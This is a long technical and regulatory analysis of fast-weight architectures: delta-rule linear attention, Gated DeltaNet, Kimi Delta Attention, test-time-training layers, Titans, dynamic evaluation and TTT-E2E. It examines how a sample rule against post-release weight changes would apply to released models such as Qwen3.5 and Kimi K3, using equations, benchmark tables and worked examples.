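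The earlier training step on a single layer, which moved a row of weights from (0.5, 1) to (0.7, 1.1), was also a delta-rule write, with key (2, 1), value (2, 3) and step size 0.1. It corrected only half of the error because the step size was small. Correcting all of it takes a step size of 1 divided by the sum of the key's squared entries, which is 1/5 for (2, 1). The second output would then have been exactly 3.

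An engineer can therefore describe the same operation as updating a memory or as training a linear model on one example. Simple addition can also be described both ways. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, derive it as a gradient step on a different loss, −(Wk)·v, which falls as the output points more strongly towards the value. The gradient of this loss is −v k^T, so the step is the same whatever W already holds. This is why addition piled the second value on top of the first. Because the writes don't depend on W, hardware can also compute them for a whole chunk of tokens at once and add them up. On this derivation, a rule that covers only changes made by gradient descent would still cover the simplest form of linear attention.

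The equivalence also works in the other direction. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) rewrites the linear layers of networks trained by gradient descent as attention over the training examples, to see which examples influence a given prediction. Even a slow weight matrix can therefore be viewed as a sum of stored key-value pairs.

The way the designer pairs keys with values determines what the matrix W learns. The standard version stores each token's value under that token's own key, so W learns to recall. Zhang and colleagues instead store each value under the previous token's key, replacing k_t with k_(t−1) in the formula, so W learns to predict what comes next. Their models stayed competitive at language modelling and got better at adding numbers longer than those in their training data.

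### DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet

A DeltaNet layer is a linear-attention layer that uses the delta rule. The layer's slow weights produce a query, a key, a value and a write strength β between 0 and 1 for each token. The model therefore learns in training how much each new value should replace the old one. Schlag and colleagues tested the design on artificial retrieval problems, English-to-German translation and language modelling, and reported benefits in all three.

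The delta rule corrects only what W returns for the current key and for keys that overlap with it. If a document moves on to a new subject, the old entries stay until something happens to overwrite them. Gated DeltaNet adds a second number, α, also between 0 and 1, which shrinks the entire matrix before each write:

W_t = α_t W_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − α_t W_(t−1) k_t) k_t^T

The corrected matrix from the example returns (0, 3) for the key (1, 0). If the next token writes (4, 0) under the key (0, 1) with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the new key returns (4, 0) and the old key returns (0, 1.5), half its previous value. If α were 0, the matrix would lose everything it held before the write. A model can therefore almost completely reset its fast weights in the middle of a document by producing an α close to 0.

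*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) compares Gated DeltaNet with DeltaNet and with Mamba2, which has a decay but no correction step. Gated DeltaNet cleared its memory more adaptively than DeltaNet, associated keys with values better than Mamba2, and beat both across a range of tasks. Mamba2 came from separate research on state-space models, but Zhang and colleagues note that its update is equivalent to a form of linear attention. A rule that covered DeltaNet because of its matrix could not easily exclude Mamba2.

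*Kimi Linear*, an October 2025 technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). KDA keeps the delta rule but lets different parts of the matrix decay at different rates.

### Which released models use these layers

Because linear attention has limited capacity, developers usually combine it with layers that can look up earlier tokens exactly. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes two kinds of hybrid among recent frontier models. One keeps a small number of softmax attention layers. The other uses sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens, so memory use stays constant as the text grows.

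Alibaba's Qwen models are of the first kind. In the public repository for the series, Qwen lists Gated Delta Networks among the main features of Qwen3.5, whose first model appeared in February 2026. Qwen describes Qwen3.8, released in August, as built on the same architectural foundation. The open models in the series range from 0.8 billion to 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba Cloud offers Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted version of the largest Qwen3.5 model, as a paid service, and Qwen3.8 is available in a chat assistant, a coding platform and an office tool.

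Qwen4 seems to continue the design. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), an engineering post written with members of the Qwen team, describes an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture in which three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet. Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen4 model on 4 December 2026. The model combines linear and sparse attention, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Given the preview, the linear part is probably Gated DeltaNet. Alibaba has not released the weights of its flagship, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026), so outsiders cannot inspect its layers.

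Moonshot AI uses KDA in its flagship model, Kimi K3. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters "built on" KDA and available through the company's website, apps and API. The *Kimi K3* model card gives the number of layers of each type. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in November. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka found that Moonshot had kept every KDA layer but replaced all the other attention layers. Raschka also lists KDA among the components of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family.

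The layer counts for the largest Qwen3.5 model come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Weights released | Layers with a delta-rule matrix | Other attention layers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 45 of 60 (Gated DeltaNet) | 15 full attention | *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* |
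| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 of 93 (KDA) | 24 full attention | Moonshot AI |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 36 of 48 (Gated DeltaNet) | 12 sparse attention | LMSYS |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 of 93 (KDA) | 24 sparse attention | Raschka |

The developers say they use these layers to reduce the cost of running their models. LMSYS explains that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a smaller KV cache because only 12 of its 48 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. Raschka also sees KDA as part of a general trend towards models that are cheaper to run. None of these companies presents the layers as a way for a model to improve itself.

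### What the sample rule would mean for them

In Kimi K3, each KDA head keeps a 128 by 128 matrix of numbers, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. If every KDA layer has the 96 heads that the model card lists, the model holds about 109 million of these numbers for each conversation, roughly one for every 26,000 of its parameters. It updates them at every token, in a context of up to about a million tokens.

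Read literally, the sample rule may already prohibit running Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. The matrix functions as a weight matrix, researchers have long called its entries fast weights, and they change after release without anyone's approval. Anyone can download these models, so the prohibition would reach beyond Alibaba and Moonshot. A student running the smallest Qwen3.5 on a laptop would break the rule as soon as the model started processing a prompt.

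A lawyer for Alibaba would probably begin with how engineers use the word "weights". An LMSYS post calls the Gated DeltaNet matrix a "fixed-size state". It describes a large lookup table in the model as "fixed model weights", which it contrasts with "mutable attention memory". Engineers who serve these models thus seem to use "weights" for numbers that come from the checkpoint and do not change. Researchers who study the mathematics use the word more broadly, so if a rule did not define it, a court would have to choose between the two usages.

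An inspection would support the lawyer's argument. In the basic design, W starts at zero for each new text, so the checkpoint contains no values for it. An inspector who compared every number in the checkpoint with its counterpart in the server's memory would find no differences at any point in a conversation. An enforcement agency that relied on this comparison would therefore miss the changes in Kimi K3, even if a court had ruled that they were changes to weights. The comparison would reveal changes in designs that replace the matrix with a small neural network and store its starting values in the checkpoint, as Cai and colleagues do.

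If the court did rule that way, and the agency found some other means of checking, Moonshot could comply by retraining the model with ordinary attention in place of its 69 KDA layers. The replacement layers would keep the keys and values of every earlier token, while KDA keeps only a fading summary. The odd result would be a model that needs far more memory for long texts and holds a more complete record of what its users typed.

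## Test-time-training layers and Titans

A delta-rule layer trains a single matrix as it processes text, and a matrix can only represent linear relations between keys and values. The memory in a test-time-training (TTT) layer can instead be any small neural network, which the layer trains by gradient descent while the larger model is running. Google's Titans adds momentum and forgetting to this method. Both designs run something that looks like ordinary training on a user's text, so the view that fast weights are just activations is harder to defend for them than for linear attention.

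### A small model inside each layer

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a layer's fixed-size memory a small model f with weights W, and treats the document being read as its training set. The idea comes from ordinary training, which compresses an enormous body of text into a fixed number of weights and often preserves the connections between the facts in it. A layer with a fixed-size memory has to do much the same with a long document.

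When token t arrives, as a list of activations x_t, the layer does three things:

1. It multiplies x_t by three matrices of slow weights to get a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t, as attention does.
2. It runs f on the key, measures how far the result is from the value, and takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the error.
3. It runs the updated f on the query and passes the answer to the rest of the network.

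In symbols, the loss and the output are

ℓ(W; x_t) = ‖f(k_t; W) − v_t‖²

z_t = f(q_t; W_t)

where W_t stands for the memory's weights after the gradient step. Nobody has to label anything, because the key and the value come from the same token. They can carry different parts of the information in it, and f reduces its error by picking up how those parts go together.

Sun and colleagues built two versions. In TTT-Linear, f is a single square matrix. In TTT-MLP, f is a multilayer perceptron with two layers, a nonlinear function between them, and a hidden layer four times as wide as the input. For keys of 64 numbers, the matrix in TTT-Linear has 4,096 weights, and the two matrices in TTT-MLP together have 32,768. Both versions also rescale f's output to a standard range and add the input back to it, which keeps the inner training stable. Without these two additions, and with a training step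 after every token, TTT-Linear is the same as DeltaNet.

The outer loop learns the three matrices that produce keys, values and queries, the starting weights W_0, and a vector that sets the step size for each token based on the token's content. The model can thus learn to let some kinds of token change its memory a lot and others hardly at all. Training these slow weights requires taking gradients of gradients, because changing them alters the inner loop's gradient steps, which in turn alter the final predictions.

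### Updating in chunks

Taking a gradient step after every token is slow because each step has to wait for the one before it. Sun and colleagues therefore process tokens in batches of 16. The hardware can compute all 16 gradients in parallel because each uses the weights from the end of the previous batch. The layer then adds up the steps.

This shortcut changes what the memory holds. Suppose again that a plain linear memory starts at zero and takes full-size steps. One token writes the value (2, 1) under the key (1, 0), and a later token writes (0, 3) under the same key. If the tokens fall in different batches, the second write replaces the first and the key returns (0, 3). If they fall in the same batch, the layer computes both gradients while the memory is empty, and the key returns the sum, (2, 4). Whether a correction in the text overwrites the original statement can therefore depend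 on where a batch ends.

Sun and colleagues compared batches of 16 tokens with a single batch for the whole text, using models with 125 million parameters and texts of 2,048 tokens. The smaller batches cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 14.05 to 12.35, a larger improvement than any other component of their design gave.

Hardware still runs more efficiently with larger chunks. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that small batches often use less than 5% of a processor's computing capacity. LaCT (large-chunk test-time training), a 2025 design, updates its weights once per chunk of, for example, 512 tokens. Every token in a chunk is answered using the weights from the chunk's start, so the memory contains nothing from earlier tokens in the same chunk. Designers usually add sliding-window attention to supply that information. LaCT also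 averages the momentum settings of all the tokens in a chunk, which loses some detail about which tokens mattered.

*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency* introduces E²-TTT, a formula that restores this detail by keeping a separate step size, momentum and decay for each token. It still gets from the start of a chunk to its end in one calculation. The researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters this way. In a test that hides a passkey in a text eight times as long as the training texts, their model found the passkey more than 90% of the time. The accuracy of earlier chunk-wise methods collapsed at that length.

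Over a document of 100,000 tokens, a design that updates its weights after every token changes them 100,000 times, while one that updates them after each chunk of 512 tokens changes them about 195 times. Engineers choose between the two mainly for speed, so a regulator who counted updates to judge how much a model modifies itself would be measuring that design choice.

### What the 2024 experiments showed

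Sun and colleagues trained models at four sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. They compared TTT layers with a standard transformer and with Mamba, then a leading design with a fixed-size memory.

With 2,000 tokens of context, the designs performed about equally well for the same amount of computation. At 8,000 tokens, both kinds of TTT layer outperformed Mamba. The gap grew with context length. On books, Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while the transformer and the TTT models kept improving up to 32,000.

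TTT-MLP's larger memory gave it a net advantage over TTT-Linear only in long texts. At 2,000 tokens, it predicted better at every model size, but its extra computation cancelled the gain. It also ran more slowly than its number of arithmetic operations would suggest. Sun and colleagues concede that it "remains to be seen" whether nonlinear memories can overcome this slowness or bring benefits that outweigh it. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the comparison left out the hybrid designs that developers now use.

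### Titans: surprise, momentum and forgetting

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, took over the basic scheme. The memory M is an MLP with one or more layers, and the inner loop trains it to return a value when given its key, with the same squared-error loss, ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖². The changes are in how the memory takes its steps:

S_t = η_t S_(t−1) − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_(t−1) + S_t

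Confusingly, θ_t is now the step size and η_t controls momentum. The model computes both, along with the forgetting rate α_t, from each token.

"Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time" calls the gradient ∇ℓ "surprise". The gradient is close to zero when the memory already returns nearly the right value for a key, so the weights barely change, but a value that is far off produces a large gradient and a large change. The paper compares this with the way people remember events that violate their expectations. Updates under the delta rule also grow with the error.

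S_t carries part of each step into the next, a standard technique called momentum. For example, suppose a memory has a single weight that starts at 0, and the first token has key 1 and value 1. The gradient is −2, so with θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1 throughout, S and M both become 0.5. If the following tokens have key 0, their own gradients are zero, but momentum still moves M to 0.7 and then to about 0.76. After that, the forgetting term outweighs momentum and M starts to fall. Without momentum and forgetting, M would have stayed at 0.5.

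Behrouz and colleagues justify momentum by saying that a surprising event holds a person's attention for a while, which makes what comes next memorable too. The arithmetic matches this only loosely, because momentum writes more of the surprising token itself, as in the example, and gives no extra weight to the tokens after it.

The forgetting term shrinks the whole memory before each step. It works like the decay in Gated DeltaNet, but with the scale reversed. An α_t near 0 keeps the old contents, and an α_t near 1 erases them, leaving only what S_t adds. The layer reads from the memory by running M on a query, without updating M's weights.

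### Three ways to join the memory to attention

Titans pairs this memory with ordinary attention over a limited stretch of text. Behrouz and colleagues treat attention as an accurate short-term memory and M as a long-term one that fades. They tried three arrangements:

- **Memory as a context (MAC).** The model cuts the text into segments. For each segment it first queries the memory and puts the answers in front of the segment as if they were extra text. Attention then reads both together, and its output updates the memory for the next segment.
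- **Memory as a gate (MAG).** The memory and sliding-window attention process the same text side by side, and a gate combines their outputs. There are no segments.
- **Memory as a layer (MAL).** The memory processes the text first and hands its output to sliding-window attention, as in most hybrid models.

They also tested the memory on its own, with no attention at all.

All three arrangements include a component misleadingly called "persistent memory", a short list of learned vectors that the model places before every input to provide information about the task. Training sets these vectors, and they stay fixed at inference. The part of Titans that changes as it reads is the "long-term memory". A law meant to stop models from rewriting themselves would not affect Titans if it banned only changes to persistent memory.

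### Which numbers change, and when they go back

| Numbers | What sets them | Do they change while the model reads? |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices that produce keys, values and queries | Outer loop | No |
| Persistent memory (Titans) | Outer loop | No |
| Starting weights of a TTT memory, W_0 | Outer loop | No |
| Current weights of the memory, W_t or M_t | Inner loop | Yes, at every token or chunk |
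| Momentum, S_t (Titans) | Inner loop | Yes |
| Step size and, in Titans, momentum and forgetting rates | Slow weights, from each token or chunk | Yes, but the slow weights behind them do not |
| Keys and values in the attention window | Slow weights, from each token | Yes, as in a KV cache |

Sun and colleagues use the same W_0 for every sequence, so a TTT memory returns to its starting weights whenever a new sequence begins. The equations in Titans start from a state M_0, but the paper's main text gives no explicit rule for returning to it. An engineer could run a user's documents through the model one after another for a month without resetting the memory to M_0 and still be following the published equations.

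Researchers also describe these numbers in ways that would matter in court under the sample rule. The defence would quote Sun and colleagues, who write that, from the outer loop's side, W is "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". A prosecutor would quote *Titans + MIRAS*, a December 2025 Google blog post for a general audience, in which Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni say the Titans architecture "actively learns and updates its own parameters as data streams in". They also write of "permanent storage" in the long-term memory, although the forgetting term can erode anything stored there.

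### What Titans achieved in early 2025

Behrouz and colleagues trained Titans at sizes from 170 million to 760 million parameters, on texts of 4,000 tokens. The scores below are for the largest size. Accuracy is the average over eight tests of language and common-sense reasoning. Transformer++ is an improved version of the standard transformer.

| Model, 760 million parameters | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy |
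|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 25.21 | 48.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 21.18 | 49.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 19.88 | 51.4% |
| Titans, memory alone | 20.04 | 51.5% |
| Titans, MAC | 19.93 | 52.5% |
| Titans, MAG | 18.61 | 52.5% |
| Titans, MAL | 19.07 | 50.9% |

Titans beats the plain transformer by a clear margin and the best hybrid by a small one. The paper states that all three arrangements beat the hybrids, but in its results MAL has lower average accuracy than Gated DeltaNet with attention, largely because of one unusually low score. The printed average for TTT at this size, 47.3%, looks like a mistake, since the eight scores beside it average 49.4%.

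The advantage was much larger when the models had to find one fact in a long distracting text. On the version of this test that was hardest for the other designs, at 16,000 tokens, TTT, Mamba2 and DeltaNet all scored zero, while the Titans memory alone scored 80.6% and MAC scored 95.2%. The memory-only result is the fairer comparison because, unlike MAC, the three rivals in this test had no attention.

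Behrouz and colleagues then tested MAC on BABILong, a benchmark that spreads the facts needed for an answer across a very long document. They report that it beat every other model in the comparison, including GPT-4 and a Llama model that had about 70 times as many parameters and could look up passages. In one of the two set-ups, they fine-tuned Titans for the task, but they do not describe GPT-4 as fine-tuned. The result shows how efficient the design is for its size, but little about how it would compare with today's models, because GPT-4 dates from 2023.

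The memory alone scored 92.7% on long texts. In separate tests, removing forgetting lowered the score to 85.6%, removing momentum lowered it to 87.1%, and replacing the MLP with a single matrix lowered it to 85.3%. Removing the persistent memory hardly made a difference. Deeper memories predicted better, but each extra layer slowed training.

*Titans* at first claimed that its models were more effective than transformers and could work with more than 2 million tokens. The abstract of the NeurIPS version calls them only "effective compared to baselines" and mentions a larger context window without giving a figure. The December 2025 blog post, however, repeats the 2 million figure.

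### Later improvements and a partial replication

The same blog post presents MIRAS, a framework that describes sequence models by four choices: the structure of the memory, the loss it minimises, how it retains old contents, and the algorithm that updates it. Titans uses an MLP, squared error, a decay, and gradient descent with momentum. Google's researchers changed the loss and the retention method to get three new models without attention. Yaad uses a loss that reacts less to outliers, such as a typo in a long document. Moneta uses stricter mathematical penalties, and Memora forces its memory to behave like a set of probabilities. According to the post, all three beat transformers and fixed-memory models of similar size.

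Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt Titans from the original paper's description because Google had not released the code it had said would be available soon. They found that the description left out details they needed, such as the number of attention heads and whether the model predicts from all the segments or only the last one. Where the paper was unclear, they tried several readings.

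Their results were mixed. In recommending films, the memory raised their main ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, slightly below an established model's 0.45. In forecasting the temperatures of electrical transformers, the memory alone did a little better than two standard methods but was less accurate than in the original paper. In filling in missing words in news articles, every version got between 5% and 6% right, and Titans and the ordinary baseline were nearly tied. The architecture did better with the memory than without it, and cutting the text into short chunks made the results worse.

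In one experiment, Di Nepi and colleagues froze everything in the model except the memory's weights, which kept learning from new articles. After 50 passes through the data, the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and then they slowly got worse. The researchers suggest that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changed memory. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that a Titans model left running would steadily improve itself, but the models tested were small and poor at the task to begin with.

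Fast weights can also drift as they keep changing. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, found this in models that reconstruct moving scenes from video frames. LaCT worked best when it took the entire input as one chunk, because over several chunks its fast weights drifted and overfitted. Ma and colleagues added a pull back towards an "anchor", a running average of earlier fast weights, and made the pull strongest for the weights that seemed most important. In a test with four chunks, this raised a standard measure of image quality from 26.9 to 30.0 decibels. The idea might be useful to someone drafting a rule for models between those with frozen weights and those whose weights change freely, although this anchor itself moves.

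### Whether any product uses Titans

No public document appears to identify a deployed product that runs on Titans. *Titans + MIRAS* describes research models and names no product. Google employees wrote both the paper and the post, but this does not show that Google uses the design in anything it sells.

Google's publications on its open models point to more familiar designs. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes a family of models with between 2.3 billion and 31 billion parameters, and Google's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, refers to a decoder-only transformer and lists a sliding attention window. In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Raschka examined the largest model and found that "the basic transformer block remains recognizable". Gemini, which Google runs on its own servers, is a separate family, so Gemma's architecture does not show which architecture Gemini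 uses.

Companies document simple delta-rule matrices in models that anyone can download, but the more striking design has no confirmed commercial use. News coverage of "AI that learns as it runs" might suggest the opposite.

### When a TTT layer is linear attention

Sun and colleagues proved that a TTT layer is the same function as a linear-attention layer if its memory is a single matrix that starts at zero, it computes every gradient at that starting point, and its step size is ½. The memory's output in each gradient calculation is then zero, so the gradient for token t is −2v_t k_t^T. A step of ½ against this gradient adds v_t k_t^T to the matrix, which is what basic linear attention adds for each token. When they built the two layers separately, both had a perplexity of 15.23.

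They also proved that a TTT layer becomes ordinary softmax attention if its "small model" has no weights and instead keeps all its training examples, answering each query with a weighted average of their values. The layer's memory is then the KV cache.

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, extended the result to memories with several nonlinear layers. Write the memory as f(x) = Wφ(x), where W is its last layer and φ stands for all the layers below. Whatever φ is, a gradient step changes W by an outer product, g φ(k)^T, in which g is the step size times the direction that would reduce the error in the output. Adding up the steps gives

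z_t = (W_0 + g_1 φ_0(k_1)^T + … + g_t φ_(t−1)(k_t)^T) φ_t(q_t)

where φ_s stands for the lower layers as they are after s tokens. This has the shape of linear attention, with φ(k) in place of the key and g in place of the value. Momentum only changes how much each g counts.

The proof requires the last layer to be linear with no constant term. TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP, as Sun and colleagues built them, rescale the output after the last layer, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. The theorem also applies only to inner loops that match keys with values, which excludes TTT-E2E because it trains on next-token prediction. Liu and colleagues say that Titans meets their assumptions, but they could not test this because they had no implementation from its developers. They ran their experiments on LaCT and a related design for images.

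More importantly, the formula is linear only in form. In ordinary linear attention, each layer computes a token's key from that token's activations alone. Here φ changes as the memory learns, so the effective key for token 500 depends nonlinearly on the 499 tokens before it. The result therefore does not contradict a theorem in *Titans* that Titans can solve some problems that require tracking a changing situation and that transformers and DeltaNet cannot solve.

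Liu and colleagues go further and conclude from their experiments that TTT layers do not really memorise anything. They retrained a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters so that every step of its inner loop increased the error instead of reducing it. Perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Replacing the memory's query inputs with keys also did no harm, and extra inner steps at inference reduced the inner loss but made the model's predictions worse.

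Training backwards can work in LaCT because its loss rewards outputs that point in the same direction as the value. Reversing the step therefore has the same effect as flipping the sign of every value, and the outer loop can learn to flip the signs back. This would not work with the squared error in Titans, because a reversed step would strengthen the old answer that it should remove. The result with extra steps also provides little evidence, because the outer loop had tuned the rest of the model for a different number of steps. Liu and colleagues explain the result the same way.

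Their simplifications are more useful to a rule-maker. Reducing the LaCT model all the way to standard linear attention raised perplexity only from 16.43 to 16.80. A smaller change, letting the inner loop update only the memory's last layer, lowered it to 15.93, the best of all the versions.

If a legislature adopted the sample rule but exempted linear attention so that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 stayed legal, a developer could build a TTT model that updates only the last layer of its memory. Its φ would be fixed and each key would depend only on its own token's activations, so the developer could cite the theorem to claim the exemption. The model would still take gradient steps on whatever its users typed, and on these figures, updating only the last layer would not reduce performance.

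## Retraining a model's own weights for each input

The memory in a TTT layer is a separate component that designers add to hold what the model reads. Other methods retrain weights that the network already uses for its ordinary computation. Those weights have their values before any input arrives, and the developer releases them in the checkpoint with the rest, so they are harder to call activations than the memory in TTT layers or linear attention.

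### Early methods for text and images

In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues let a language model take a gradient step at every word of the text they were testing it on, a procedure that goes by the name of dynamic evaluation. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, took a step only after every five words and added a pull back towards the trained weights:

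θ_i = θ_(i−1) − η∇ℓ(s_i) + λ(θ_0 − θ_(i−1))

Here s_i is the latest five-word segment, θ_0 stands for the weights from ordinary training, and λ is the strength of the pull. If λ were 0.01, half of any change would fade after about 69 segments, or 345 words.

Retraining lowered the perplexity of a strong model of the time from 57.7 to 51.1 on newspaper text and from 66.1 to 44.3 on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia articles came in their original order, so the model could use what it had learned from one article on the next. Part of the larger gain on Wikipedia probably depended on not resetting the weights between articles.

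Krause and colleagues also tried keeping the original weights fixed and training a small extra matrix that started at zero, so that they wouldn't need a separate copy of the model for every text. The matrix had about 250,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 46 million in the model, and gave roughly two thirds of the improvement. The same four researchers later applied dynamic evaluation to transformers in *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019).

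The name "test-time training" comes from work on images. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a network with shared early layers and two branches, one to identify the object in a picture and one to predict how far the picture had been rotated. The rotation task can be used on a new, unlabelled picture because the software sets the angle. The network takes ten gradient steps on this task, which change the shared layers, and then identifies the object. The standard version discards the changes after each picture, while an online version takes one step per picture and keeps the changes. On badly corrupted images, the online version's accuracy was still rising towards the end of a run of 50,000.

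*Tent* (2020) adjusts the model to make its predictions less uncertain, as measured by their entropy, and needs no second task. A model that gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each has an entropy of 0.69, and one that gives them 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Entropy falls as the model becomes more confident, whether or not it is right. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), Tent changes only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a suitable range. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists prompts, small adapters and entire models among the things that researchers now update at test time.

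### One adapter for each ARC puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models used to do badly on ARC because each puzzle has its own rule and gives only a few examples of it.

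In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) turned each puzzle into its own training set, without needing the answer to the puzzle itself. If a puzzle has four example pairs, hiding the answer to one and keeping the other three as examples gives a practice puzzle with a known answer. Doing this for each pair gives four. The software then flips, rotates and recolours the grids and shuffles the order of the examples to produce up to 250 practice puzzles.

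The model trains on these for two passes using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 128, the setting for ARC, B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, for a total of about 1 million weights. Each puzzle gets a new adapter. Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one processor, or roughly seven minutes each.

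An 8-billion-parameter model that Akyürek and colleagues had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles went from 18.3% to 47.1% on the 400 public validation puzzles. The 47.1% score also involved voting among answers to flipped and rotated versions of each puzzle, so the adapters may not account for the whole gain. Combined with another team's model and a system that writes programs, the method reached about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%. The same combination scored 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles.

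In a smaller test on ARC, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 24% fewer puzzles with one shared adapter than with a separate adapter for each puzzle. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language tasks, a shared adapter did better than separate ones. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that training on one language task helps with the others, while ARC puzzles look alike but follow conflicting rules. Discarding what a model learned from one task can therefore improve or worsen its next answer, depending on how the tasks are related.

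These scores are now of historical interest. In the same paper's comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 82.8% on the public puzzles without the adapters. When a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025, o3 solved only 4% of it, but current models are so much stronger that this figure doesn't show how well they would do. Research on the method continues in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), which studies two newer systems, VARC and TRM.

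LoRA also complicates the sample rule, because the original weights can stay unchanged in memory while an adapter is in use. An inspector who compared only those weights with the approved file would find no difference, even though the model was computing with W + BA. To cover LoRA, the rule would have to count an added matrix as a change to the weights. It would then also cover the extra matrix that Krause and colleagues used in 2017.

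### TTT-E2E: training on the document itself

Tandon and colleagues introduced TTT-E2E (for "end-to-end") in December 2025. It updates a transformer much as dynamic evaluation does. The main difference is that in TTT-E2E, ordinary training prepares the model for the updates.

The starting point is a transformer whose attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. The model reads a document in chunks of about 1,000 tokens. After each chunk, it computes how badly it predicted the tokens in it, using the same next-token loss as in ordinary training, and takes one gradient step:

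W_i = W_(i−1) − η × (the average of ∇ℓ_t(W_(i−1)) over the tokens in chunk i)

A document of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 steps. TTT-E2E has one loss, at the final output of the whole network, whereas Titans and similar designs have a separate inner loss in each memory layer.

A transformer consists of repeated blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP. TTT-E2E updates only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks, which is six blocks in a 24-layer model. Tandon and colleagues froze the attention, normalisation and embedding layers because updating them made the outer loop unstable. They also gave each updated block a second MLP that never changes at test time, to protect what the model learned in training. To keep the comparison fair, they narrowed the MLPs throughout the network so that the total number of parameters stayed the same.

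In a model with 760 million parameters, 88 million weights change, or about one in nine. Kimi K3 is a far larger model, but it rewrites about as many numbers in its linear-attention layers.

### Learning where to start

Ordinary training looks for weights that predict well if they stay fixed. Dynamic evaluation then changes those weights anyway. TTT-E2E removes this mismatch by having the outer loop minimise the loss that the model incurs while it is updating:

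L(W_0) = the average of ℓ_t(W_(i−1)) over all the tokens t in all the chunks i

Every W_i depends on the starting weights W_0, so the outer loop can compute how a small change in W_0 would affect predictions many steps later. This again requires gradients of gradients. In a small experiment on a network with no attention layers, updates from ordinary starting weights barely improved the predictions. When the starting weights were trained to be updated this way, the network did almost as well as one with full attention.

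The preparation improves predictions even before the first update. For the first 1,000 tokens of a document, TTT-E2E performs the same computation as a transformer with full attention, yet it predicts better. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because its weights need only be good for the current chunk, while fixed weights must be good for every later part of the text. If a company switched the updates off to comply with the sample rule, the model would therefore be left with weights suited to the opening of a document and would probably predict the rest less well.

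### Quality, speed and cost

The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 164 billion tokens. TTT-E2E had a lower loss on books than full attention at every context length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and its lead stayed about the same as the context grew. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind full attention on the longer texts. The differences are small. For the 760-million-parameter model with 8,000 tokens of context, the loss was 2.805, against 2.827 for a transformer without updates, which makes its perplexity about 2% lower.

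Because the attention window has a fixed size, reading a token takes the same time anywhere in the text. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E read its input 2.7 times as fast as full attention. However, training took 3.4 times as long as for full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training, although it was 1.2 times as fast at 128,000.

The model was also very poor at finding an exact detail. In one test, Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a long text:

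| Length of text (tokens) | Share of text inside the attention window | Passkey found by TTT-E2E | Passkey found by full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
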